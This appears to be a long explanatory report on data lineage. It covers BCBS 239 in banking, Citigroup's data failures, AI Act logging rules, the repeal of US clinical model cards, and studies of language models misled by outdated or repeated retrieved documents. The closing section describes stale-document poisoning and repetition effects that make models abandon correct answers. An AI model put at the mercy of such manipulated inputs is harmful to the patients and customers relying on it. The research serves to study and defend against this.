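Most datasheets are voluntary, but since January 2016 supervisors have expected the world's largest banks to be able to trace their risk figures. The rules are in the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), known as BCBS 239. The committee consists of bank supervisors from many countries, and national authorities decide how to apply its standards. The committee has followed banks' progress since 2013, so BCBS 239 is an unusually long test of whether outside pressure can get organisations to keep lineage records.

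### Why the Basel Committee acted

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if one borrower, industry or country got into trouble, because the figures were in the separate systems of subsidiaries and business lines. Some banks therefore failed to manage their risks. According to the Basel Committee, this had severe consequences for those banks and for the whole financial system.

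Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for supervisors. Four of the principles for banks matter most for tracing.

| Principle | What a bank should be able to do | For one large borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Produce reliable figures, mostly automatically | The total agrees with the bank's accounts |
| Completeness | Include all important risks across the group | The total includes loans from foreign subsidiaries |
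| Timeliness | Produce current figures as fast as the risk requires | The total is ready quickly in a crisis |
| Adaptability | Answer questions that nobody planned for | The bank can also add up its loans to the borrower's whole industry |

None of the principles mentions lineage by name, but a bank that cannot trace a total back to individual loans has no good way to show that the total is accurate or to recalculate it when someone asks a new question.

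The committee also wants each bank to name owners for its data in both business and IT. The business owner must ensure that staff enter the data correctly and keep it current. A bank that follows BCBS 239 should therefore be able to identify the person responsible for a record, which US officials could not do for the Chinese embassy's address in Belgrade. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) describes one bank where anyone who is unsure what a figure means asks its owner, who must also correct any errors.

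### What the European Central Bank asks for

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of 25 of them in 2016 and found that none had fully followed the BCBS 239 principles. It wrote to all the large banks in 2019 and, after they made too little progress, published its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024).

Under the guide, a bank should keep complete, up-to-date lineage for every data attribute behind its key risk indicators, from initial data capture to the final report. The bank can then put its checks in the right places and quickly find the source of an error. An attribute is typically a column in a table, so this is column-level lineage, which cannot show when a particular loan's balance was last updated.

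Each bank should also keep a register of known data problems that lists the cause and effect of each one and a deadline for fixing it. With a register like this, the outdated target records that DIA analysts reported to their superiors could have had deadlines for correction.

The ECB also addressed slow reports. In its 2016 review, the ECB found that many monthly risk reports had taken 40 or more working days to produce. A report on the end of March that took 40 working days would reach the board in late May, and its figures would be about 12 weeks old when the April report replaced it. The guide says that banks generally cannot react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days. Even at that limit, the March figures would be about eight weeks old before the board got new ones.

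### One number on its way to the board

Suppose a bank limits its total exposure to Halvik, an invented shipping company, to €300 million. Exposure is the amount the bank could lose if Halvik failed. Head office has lent Halvik money and traded with it, and a foreign subsidiary has lent it more. On 31 March, the bank's exposures to Halvik are as follows.

| Source | True amount | Amount in the board report | How the figure travels |
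|---|---|---|---|
| Head office's loan system | €180 million | €180 million | Automatic transfer |
| Trading system | €20 million | €20 million | Automatic transfer |
| Subsidiary's loan system | €140 million | €90 million | Spreadsheet |
| Total | €340 million | €290 million | |

The subsidiary's loan stood at €90 million on 28 February and grew by €50 million on 20 March. On 2 April, the March figures had still not reached head office, so an analyst there typed February's €90 million into a spreadsheet and uploaded it. The central risk database recorded the upload date and labelled the figure as the position on 31 March. The board therefore saw a total under the limit, although the bank was €40 million over it.

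A backward trace from the board report reaches the central database and then the spreadsheet, where it ends at a typed number with no link to anything earlier. The database kept the entry date, 2 April, but not the observation date, 28 February. Column-level lineage would be the same if the analyst had typed the right number. It would at least show an auditor that this part of the total came through a spreadsheet, which is a good place to start checking.

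The committee allows spreadsheets if a bank has effective controls over them. The ECB wants a second person to check manual steps, with a log of every change, until the bank automates the important steps. If that person compares the database with the spreadsheet, both will show €90 million, so the check will be circular. The committee's advice to compare risk data with its sources, including the accounts, is better here because the subsidiary's accounts for 31 March would show €140 million.

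A bank can also leave a loan out of its total. If the subsidiary had listed its customer as "HVK Maritime", software adding up loans to Halvik might have skipped that loan. The committee therefore asks banks to use one identifier for each customer across the group, and its 2013 paper mentions a project to give every party to a financial transaction a worldwide code.

### Ten years of progress reports

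Banks had three years to prepare for the 2016 deadline, and their confidence fell as it approached. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reported that 10 banks surveyed in 2013 expected to miss the deadline, and that 14 of 31 expected to miss it a year later.

Supervisors found three banks fully compliant with BCBS 239 in 2017. In 2019 they found none among 34, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020). In that assessment, 29 of the 34 banks expected to comply fully by 2021, but in June 2022 only two of 31 were fully compliant.

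Full compliance is a strict measure, because a bank needs the top mark on all eleven principles. PwC's *BCBS veröffentlicht 7. Fortschrittsbericht zur Umsetzung von BCBS 239* reports an average mark of 3.17 out of 4 in 2022, and a 3 means a bank needs only minor further work. But the average was 3.14 in 2019, so the banks barely improved in three years. Some marks may have fallen because supervisors examined banks more closely, which would hide some real progress.

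Old computer systems and manual processes remained the main obstacles, and several banks still lacked complete lineage. The committee also found that many banks' improvement programmes had too little money and board attention. Some banks considered themselves fully compliant while still running multi-year programmes to fix their data. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as separate.

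When banks were slow to comply, supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or required independent reviews. They seldom restricted a bank's business or made it hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A letter costs a bank much less than a new data system, which probably helps explain the slow progress. The Basel Committee recommended tougher measures in 2023, and the ECB warned in its 2024 guide that banks could face penalties and, in severe cases, lose board members.

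The newest statement, the Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, still describes lineage as a challenge and gives no new count of compliant banks.

### Citigroup's orders

Regulators did impose large penalties on Citigroup. In summer 2020, the bank mistakenly paid $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. Banking Dive reported that staff had made the payment manually and that the bank blamed human error.

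That October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued consent orders against Citi, which are binding agreements to fix problems. Citi also paid a $400 million fine, according to American Banker's *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*. The OCC found that the bank's risk management, internal controls and data governance were inadequate for its size and complexity. It told Citi to redesign its data systems so that as many transactions as possible could go through without manual steps.

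The regulators issued these orders under US law and were not directly enforcing BCBS 239. But Citi is one of the 31 banks in the committee's 2022 assessment, and the orders covered many of the same weaknesses.

In July 2024, the two regulators fined Citi again, this time almost $136 million, because it had made too little progress on data quality and risk controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025). The OCC also amended its order to make the bank show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. Chief executive Jane Fraser acknowledged that Citi had not moved quickly enough on data quality, Banking Exchange's *Citibank fined 136 million over unresolved data issues* reported.

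Regulators were more satisfied with Citi by late 2025. According to *Citigroup gets regulatory relief as Fed lifts trading risk notices* (Poddar, 2025), the Federal Reserve withdrew formal notices about the bank's trading risks after it dealt with problems, including some with data. On 18 December, the OCC removed its 2024 amendment to the 2020 order, but the order itself remained in force because the amendment had only supplemented it (OCC, 2025). Citi (2025) said that most of its improvement programmes were at or nearly at their targets.

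As of October 2026, Citi planned to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, hoping to end the 2020 orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026), which is based on Reuters reporting.

A month later, Reuters reported that Citi had understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for risk, and regulators use them to set how much capital it needs. At the international minimum of 8%, $35 billion would require $2.8 billion of capital. According to Butcher (2026), in *This could be good news for Citi people*, the error arose when staff recorded some trades and reportedly involved an internal Citi model used in place of a standard one with regulatory approval. Citi said it had put more capital into the subsidiary, which had stayed above the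 regulatory minimum throughout.

Column-level lineage might have looked correct here too. Finding the affected trades required a record of which model had calculated each trade's risk.

Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, told reporters that the error was not huge for a bank of Citi's size but would complicate its exit from the orders. Some analysts thought it was unlikely to prevent that exit, according to the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie (2026). The error occurred in the kind of figure that six years of work was supposed to make reliable, though a single error is weak evidence about the work as a whole.

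### The argument about cost

Banks object that lineage costs a lot and that the rules are vague about how much lineage is enough. The committee conceded in 2013 that better data systems need large investments whose benefits may take years to appear, but said, without giving figures, that it believed the benefits would outweigh the costs. In its 2026 newsletter, the committee acknowledged that lineage takes a lot of work to document and maintain, and that banks have trouble finding suitable software.

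There is also little evidence on the benefits. The ECB cites industry studies from McKinsey and Deloitte, which both sell advice to banks, and admits that banks rarely keep systematic records of what bad data costs them. One bank in the 2023 progress report inventoried its overlapping data stores, closed some and greatly reduced duplication, but the report gives no figure for the money saved.

Citi's finance chief said in 2024 that the bank was spending $250 million on repairs, including new data staff. This can hardly be the total cost, because Butcher reports that Citi hired thousands of people for the work, and 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $250 million in a single year. The figure also covers much more than lineage.

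The supervisors' claim that lineage pays for itself is plausible but unproven. A bank could get better evidence by recording how many hours its staff spend finding the causes of errors in one report, before and after it documents that report's lineage.

The ECB answered 308 comments on its draft guide in its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024). The Belgian bank KBC wanted institutions to deal with financial risk data first, and the ECB replied that each bank should set its own priorities. The European Banking Federation asked what the guide meant by a "reasonably short time frame". The ECB would not name a date, saying that the time frame depended on how serious a bank's problems were, how long they had lasted and the bank's record. That is fair to banks with difficult systems, but it makes it easier for a slow bank to argue that it still has time.

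Banks also asked how detailed lineage had to be. In a passage that the software vendor Solidatus quotes, the ECB said that lineage showing only which systems feed which is not enough. But it required lineage only for the data needed to calculate the key risk indicators that a bank uses to steer its business.

The committee's 2020 report accepts manual processes where a bank controls them well, but says they work less well as a risk becomes more complex or volatile. A monthly spreadsheet might therefore be good enough for a slowly changing group of mortgages, but is a poor way to report a loan that can grow by €50 million in a day.

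### AI models in lending

BCBS 239 has covered banks' main risk models since 2013, including those that estimate how likely borrowers are to default. The ECB's guide covers the data that banks use to develop such models and the models' results. These expectations therefore still apply when a bank replaces an older model with one based on AI.

Supervisors have said little more about AI. In 2023, the committee found that AI had not yet materially changed how banks compile their risk data. Banks hoped it would help them document and maintain lineage, but many lacked the good data they would need first. The 2026 newsletter says that adoption is still at an early stage and that data management matters more with AI, because the quality of a system's output depends on the quality of its data. The newsletter sets no separate lineage rules for AI models and is not presented as new guidance.

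The existing rules fit board reports better than single lending decisions. Suppose a model reads a reported exposure to Halvik of €290 million and recommends lending it another €5 million, which appears to fit under the €300 million limit. To check this, a loan officer needs the date of the subsidiary's figure, which column-level lineage doesn't supply.

The newsletter does suggest treating results more cautiously when a bank knows the data behind them has problems. The ECB similarly expects banks to add a safety margin to their risk calculations when poor data could make them underestimate a risk. The bank in the example could add 20% to any exposure figure more than 30 days old. On 31 March, the February figure of €90 million would then count as €108 million and the total as €308 million, so the model could not recommend the new loan without a person reviewing it. But the rule works only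 if the February date stays with the figure when the analyst uploads the spreadsheet.

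## Two laws on AI inputs: the EU AI Act and the US rule on clinical software

Bank supervisors treat AI mainly as one more user of risk data. Two newer sets of rules apply to AI systems directly. The European Union's AI Act (2024) governs how makers and users of high-risk systems handle training data, logs and inputs. In the US, the HTI-1 rule required developers of health-record software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supplied, such as those that warn of sepsis.

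As of early December 2026, the EU's duties for high-risk systems are at least a year from taking effect, and the US requirement ends in about three weeks.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, while a deployer, such as a hospital that buys an AI tool, uses the system in its work. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. They also include AI in products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with the July 2026 amendments marked.

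Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a system. A provider has to consider where the data came from, why any personal data in it was originally collected, and how the data was labelled, cleaned, updated or combined. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

Annex IV says the technical documentation must describe, among other things, the provenance of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it. The annex mentions "datasheets" by name. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request, but does not have to publish it.

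Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people spot risks and monitor how the system works in practice. But for most systems, the article does not list what a log must contain. A provider could arguably comply by recording the time of each recommendation and any error messages, without saving the data the system read.

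Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. To the extent they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

"Sufficiently representative" describes how well a sample matches a population, so it is an awkward test for a single record such as the entry for building B. An authority could reasonably decide that the entry's description from 2014 was no longer relevant to an evacuation in 2026. But the article sets no age limit and does not mention observation dates, so a deployer could still argue that the building's recorded use was the kind of data the system needed.

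The words "to the extent" also tie the duty to how much control the deployer has over the data. A city that runs its own building register controls its contents, while a hospital that receives part of a patient's history from a national system has much less control. The Act does not give that system's operator a matching duty to the hospital.

### Stricter logs for face recognition

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. An example is running faces from a station's cameras against a police watch list. For these systems, the log must record at least:

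- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose police search camera footage in May, and the system matches a man to a watch list. A court cancelled the warrant for him in March, but the police are using a February copy of the list. An investigator could use the log to find out which database the system had searched, then ask whoever maintains it about the warrant. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers had to fight in court for years to learn how her name had been put on each US watch list.

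The Act requires the log to name the database but not its version, so the log would not have to show that the copy dated from February. It would contain the man's image only because there was a match. An investigator checking how often the system had missed people on the list would have no images of them to test. Keeping only matched images protects passers-by, whose faces the police would otherwise have to store.

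The Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Two careful officers comparing the photographs would probably notice if the camera had caught a different man, but they would not learn from the photographs that the warrant had been cancelled.

### When the EU duties start

An amending law known as the digital omnibus has delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Many web pages still give the old date. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates.

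| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as face recognition and emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would check compliance, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected. This is a fair reason to postpone the logging rules, since the Act specifies little about what a log should contain, but a weaker reason to postpone the rules on training data, because a provider can record where its data came from without a standard.

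Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A company could sell a triage tool in November 2027, and hospitals could use it for years without the logs that newer systems must keep. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

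The rules for medical AI could also change before they take effect. The omnibus lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. Orrick reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the legal measure clarifying this. Someone investigating a medical tool in 2029 may therefore have to look for the logging duty in medical device law.

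### What US software had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in late 2023, and developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply.

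From January 2025, certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool supplied with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The requirement covered any tool that the developer supplied as part of a certified product, even one built by another company, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. A tool that a hospital built for itself did not need all 31 attributes.

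The attributes are like a data card, but they describe a finished tool as well as its data. Some cover the developer, funding, intended use and known risks. The following attributes concern data or upkeep.

| Attribute | What a hospital could learn |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including patients in the training data | Whether the developer left out children, for example |
| Use of demographic, social and health-assessment data as inputs | Whether a patient's race or housing affects the prediction |
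| Representativeness of the training data | Which groups of patients the tool has seen little of |
| Relevance of the training data to the intended setting | Whether data from large city hospitals suits a rural clinic |
| Source of the data for outside testing | Whether anyone tested the tool on other hospitals' patients |
| Monitoring over time | How often someone checks that the predictions are still accurate |
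| Updates | How often the developer revises the tool |

The upkeep here concerns the model, not patients' records. A developer could report that it updated a tool every year and tested it every month, even if the tool read a medication list that nobody had checked since 2020. The input attribute is also narrow. Developers had to disclose whether their tools used certain kinds of personal data but not list every input, so a hospital might not learn that a tool read the medication list.

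HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists release and revision dates among the attributes carried over from older decision support rules, but these dates apply to the tool itself. The older attributes also include a citation for the research behind the tool, which could help a hospital find advice based on a paper that a journal later retracted.

Software had to present the attributes in plain language, but it could put them behind a link or several levels down in a menu. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

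### How ONC removed the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes, which it by now called "model cards". Its HTI-5 proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven others, including the one that contained these attributes.

The agency retreated from much of this plan. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But ONC still dropped the model card requirements. Developers no longer have to display source attributes, manage the risks of predictive tools, or keep reviewing both, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reports that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few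 provisions that follow on 1 January.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The proposal had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's wish to deregulate AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

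Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the argument about the FDA does not cover them. Only the rule against discrimination still applies to those tools, and a tool that reads outdated records for every group of patients alike would not obviously break it.

The department expects the whole of HTI-5 to save developers $108.1 million a year, which it converts to a present value of $1.55 billion by assuming that the savings continue forever. Most of the rule has nothing to do with AI, so the cost of the cards' source attributes could be a small part of the savings.

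ONC also argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lighter requirements will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. That may be true of health-record software in general, but a hospital choosing among more predictive tools has more use for a standard description of each.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents software makers, welcomed the final rule in general terms, saying that it was still evaluating the rule but that several changes would help both developers and care providers. Its statement doesn't mention source attributes. Most developers probably don't object, since they will have less to write and update, but the statement is not evidence that the cards had held back investment.

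Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters opposed the change. Some argued that the real readers of the cards were the hospital teams that buy AI tools, approve them and check their safety. Hospitals and clinicians as a whole may not have shared this view, because people who expect to lose something are more likely to write to an agency. Opposition also came from outside health care. In a February letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

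### How often clinicians looked

There is little evidence on how often clinicians used the cards. ONC said they rarely opened them, but Nonalgorithmic's account of that statement gives no figure, and nobody appears to have published one. The claim is more believable because the blog accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside, even though it opposes the removal. The system's design also supports the claim, since a doctor on shift has little reason to click through two menus to read how a developer chose its training data years earlier.

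ONC also had little time to gather evidence. It proposed the removal less than a year after developers had to comply, when many hospitals were probably still using tools bought before the cards existed.

A card could be useful even if few clinicians opened it. For example, a hospital committee of eight might read it once and reject a tool that 2,000 clinicians would have used. Asking committees how often a card had changed a decision would therefore be a better test than measuring use by clinicians. Software that records which screens people open could also show whether the readers were clinicians or committee members.

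Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts and again with each model update. This could work for a large hospital group with its own lawyers and data scientists, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Hospitals may also ask for slightly different information, which would create some of the paperwork that ONC wanted to remove.

The blog also recommends recording every recommendation that staff override. Its example is WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. So the reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Source attributes would not have revealed this,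 because they describe how a tool performed in tests, not what staff later did with its output.

### One outdated medication list

A hypothetical patient, Marta, illustrates what an investigator could learn from each law. A nurse last asked Marta about her medicines four years ago. Two years ago, a clinic elsewhere prescribed her clopidogrel, which helps prevent blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. One year ago, the hospital copied her medication list into a new record system, which gave every entry that day's date.

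Marta now comes to the hospital with an irregular heartbeat. An AI tool reads the list, finds no clopidogrel, predicts a low risk of bleeding and recommends a blood thinner. The doctor prescribes it without asking what else she takes. She takes it along with her clopidogrel and bleeds badly.

Suppose first that this happens in Vienna in 2029, with a tool that counts as a high-risk medical device, went on sale that year and has to meet the Act's full requirements. The authorities could demand the provider's documentation and learn where the training data came from. They might find that the developers had trained the model on carefully checked medication lists, in which case it might never have encountered one as outdated as Marta's.

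The investigator would then check the log. If it contained the inputs, it would show that the tool had read a list without clopidogrel. If it contained only the time and the result, the investigator would have to reconstruct the list from the hospital's records, which staff may have corrected after the bleeding. Either way, the log would not have to show when the nurse last spoke to Marta. If her family complained after seven months, the hospital might already have lawfully deleted the log, unless medical-records rules required it to keep the log longer.

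Marta herself could learn less, because the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI only for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include emergency triage, so a patient whom a triage system had placed at the back of the queue could invoke the right. Marta's tool is high-risk as a medical device, not under Annex III, so she could not.

Suppose the same thing happens in Ohio on 10 December 2026, while HTI-1 still applies, and the tool came with the hospital's certified software. An investigator could read the tool's source attributes to learn which patients the developer had trained it on, how well it had performed in tests, and how often the developer updated it. These attributes would be the same for every patient, so they could not show what the tool had read about Marta. The most useful one would be the entry on known risks. If the developer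 had written there that predictions were unreliable when the medication list was incomplete, the hospital could have told staff to check the list first.

From 28 December, the hospital's software would no longer need to provide the card. The investigator would depend on the hospital's contract and on whatever the developer chose to disclose.

| Question | EU AI Act, once it applies | HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 |
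|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | The provider's documentation must describe this | The card describes which patients the developer included |
| What did the tool read about Marta? | The log may show this | The card cannot show this |
| When did someone last ask Marta about her medicines? | Nothing has to show this | Nothing has to show this |
| Must the doctor see a warning that the list is old? | No | No |

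An authority could still decide that the Vienna hospital had broken the Act because a four-year-old medication list was not relevant input data. But that decision would come after Marta had been harmed, and it would depend on how the authority interpreted the word "relevant".

The Act does offer a more reliable way to limit how old the input data can be. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to specify the input data where appropriate, and Article 26 requires the hospital to follow those instructions. If the instructions required staff to have confirmed the medication list within the past 24 hours, the hospital would have to comply. The provider is well placed to choose the limit because it can test how quickly the predictions worsen as the lists age. But it also has a commercial reason to leave the limit out, since a tool that needs a nurse's time for every patient is harder to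 sell.

The Ohio hospital could put the same condition in its contract. In both places, the record system would have to keep the observation date, and Marta's system did not.

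## Experiments on whether language models notice old or withdrawn sources

Neither law requires anyone to warn Marta's doctor that her medication list is four years old. A language model that reads hospital documents before it answers could in principle notice the list's age, since it processes a date or the word "withdrawn" like any other text. In experiments since 2024, models' success has depended mostly on whether the warning reaches them and how explicit it is.

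### How retrieval drops the date

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a typical retrieval system for PDF files:

1. Software cuts each file into passages of at most 1,000 characters, or roughly 165 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database stores the numbers with the file's name and the page.
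3. When someone asks a question, the system turns it into numbers too and fetches the 20 passages with the most similar ones.
4. A reranker, which compares the passages with the question more closely, puts them in a new order. The language model writes an answer from the top five.

Suppose a hospital has a guideline on blood thinners, with its authors, its date and a "withdrawn" stamp on the cover. A passage from page 14 gives a dose but none of that information. The database could store the date and the stamp alongside the passage as metadata. But in the setup that *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, metadata is separate from the passage's text, so a developer has to add it to the text or encode it in some other way before it can affect the search.

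Ranking sources by their similarity to a question doesn't reliably exclude outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so the system may fetch either one. The same paper reports that VersionRAG, which tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of questions about such documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

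A model can also lose a date when it summarises what it has read. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), AI "builders" turned a company's documents and chats into a customer-support agent that worked without the original documents. If a builder leaves a rule's date out of its notes, the agent cannot recover it.

### What one outdated document does

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. It has 96,124 questions, each with a current answer, an outdated answer and a passage supporting each answer. They tested three models on 10,000 of the questions. The prompt included today's date, the date each passage was last modified and an instruction to prioritise the most current information.

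The table compares two tests. In one, the model read a current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the other, it also read one outdated passage. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Wrong, without it | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 69% | 19% |
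| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Putting the oldest passage first instead of the newest lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 88% to 74% and raised Qwen 7B's from 41% to 62%. A developer who tuned the order for one model could therefore make another much less accurate.

These models date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.5 also did badly in a harder test. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official answer had changed. They gave a model one outdated document per question, using only questions it had answered correctly without documents. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

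Some of this may have happened because the models were told to follow the document. When the prompt gave no instruction about the document, the document overturned 30% of Llama 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 7B's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The paper's main text doesn't specify which prompt GPT-5.5 received. Many hospitals would want a model to put their guidelines above its memory, and that instruction worked almost perfectly with up-to-date documents, but it becomes dangerous when nobody removes old guidelines.

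Current models handle conflicts between sources more easily when they can see both versions. Devanathan and colleagues tested seven frontier models as builders. One test used a small collection to which they had added archived pages and drafts that contradicted the current rules. The agents generally discarded contradictory material that was visibly dated. But when the current rule was missing, they could fall back on a retired note, and gaps in the written policy caused severe failures with every model. A support agent that can't find a current rule should pass the customer to a person.

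### Which source wins a conflict

Early work on conflicting documents studied their content rather than their authorship. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan and colleagues (2024) gave models a controversial yes-or-no question and two paragraphs that supported opposite answers. They tested both paragraph orders and counted how often the model's answer matched each paragraph's. They also asked the models whether a paragraph was persuasive, but the replies had little relation to those counts. An auditor therefore learns little by asking a model which evidence it finds convincing.

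In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source instead. They gave 13 models with publicly downloadable weights two contradictory tables about an invented person, building or organisation, so that the models couldn't know the answer from training. Most models favoured a government office over a newspaper, and both over an individual or a social media account. That is a sensible default, although someone who has just visited a building can know more about it than the city's register records.

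The models stopped following this ranking when the same text appeared twice. Showing one social media account's table twice made every model favour it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When a single table named two accounts as its sources, the models mostly still favoured the government's, so repeating the text had more influence than adding a source. Analysts made a similar mistake with Curveball's hundred reports, and retrieval makes this mistake easy to repeat because the top five passages may all be copies of one page.

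Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model reduced the effect by almost 80%. A developer could also remove duplicates before the search, but Schuster and colleagues point out that this is hard with real documents, which rarely repeat each other word for word.

### Medical guidance that has changed

A model can also give outdated medical advice that it learned in training, without reading any documents. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years, and the models did better on the older answers.

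*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 721 multiple-choice questions based on differences between old and new clinical guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Giving models search tools changed their results by between −3% and +14%.

Among current guidelines, accuracy also declined gradually from older to newer ones, instead of dropping suddenly at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because new guidance appears less often in the training text. A developer's published cut-off date is therefore a poor guide to what a model knows, since it is closer to the date a record was entered than the date its contents were observed.

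Giving the model the new guideline solves most of the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the evidence that had replaced it for each of 1,709 changes in recommendations. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new recommendation.

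| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

For example, suppose an old guideline recommends a drug for everyone over 60, and a new one limits it to people over 60 with kidney disease. An answer that says the recommendation is now narrower but doesn't mention kidney disease reflects the change without fully including it.

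The problem is mostly omission. Only 5.9% of Qwen's answers kept outdated content. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of its answers, with difficult cases overrepresented, and found 144 incomplete. Of those, 61 were clinically incorrect. Many incomplete answers would do no harm, but even a doctor who knew that guidance had changed could miss an error in the details.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

Tests since 2025 have shown that chatbots often miss that a journal has retracted, or withdrawn, a published paper. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or other concern.

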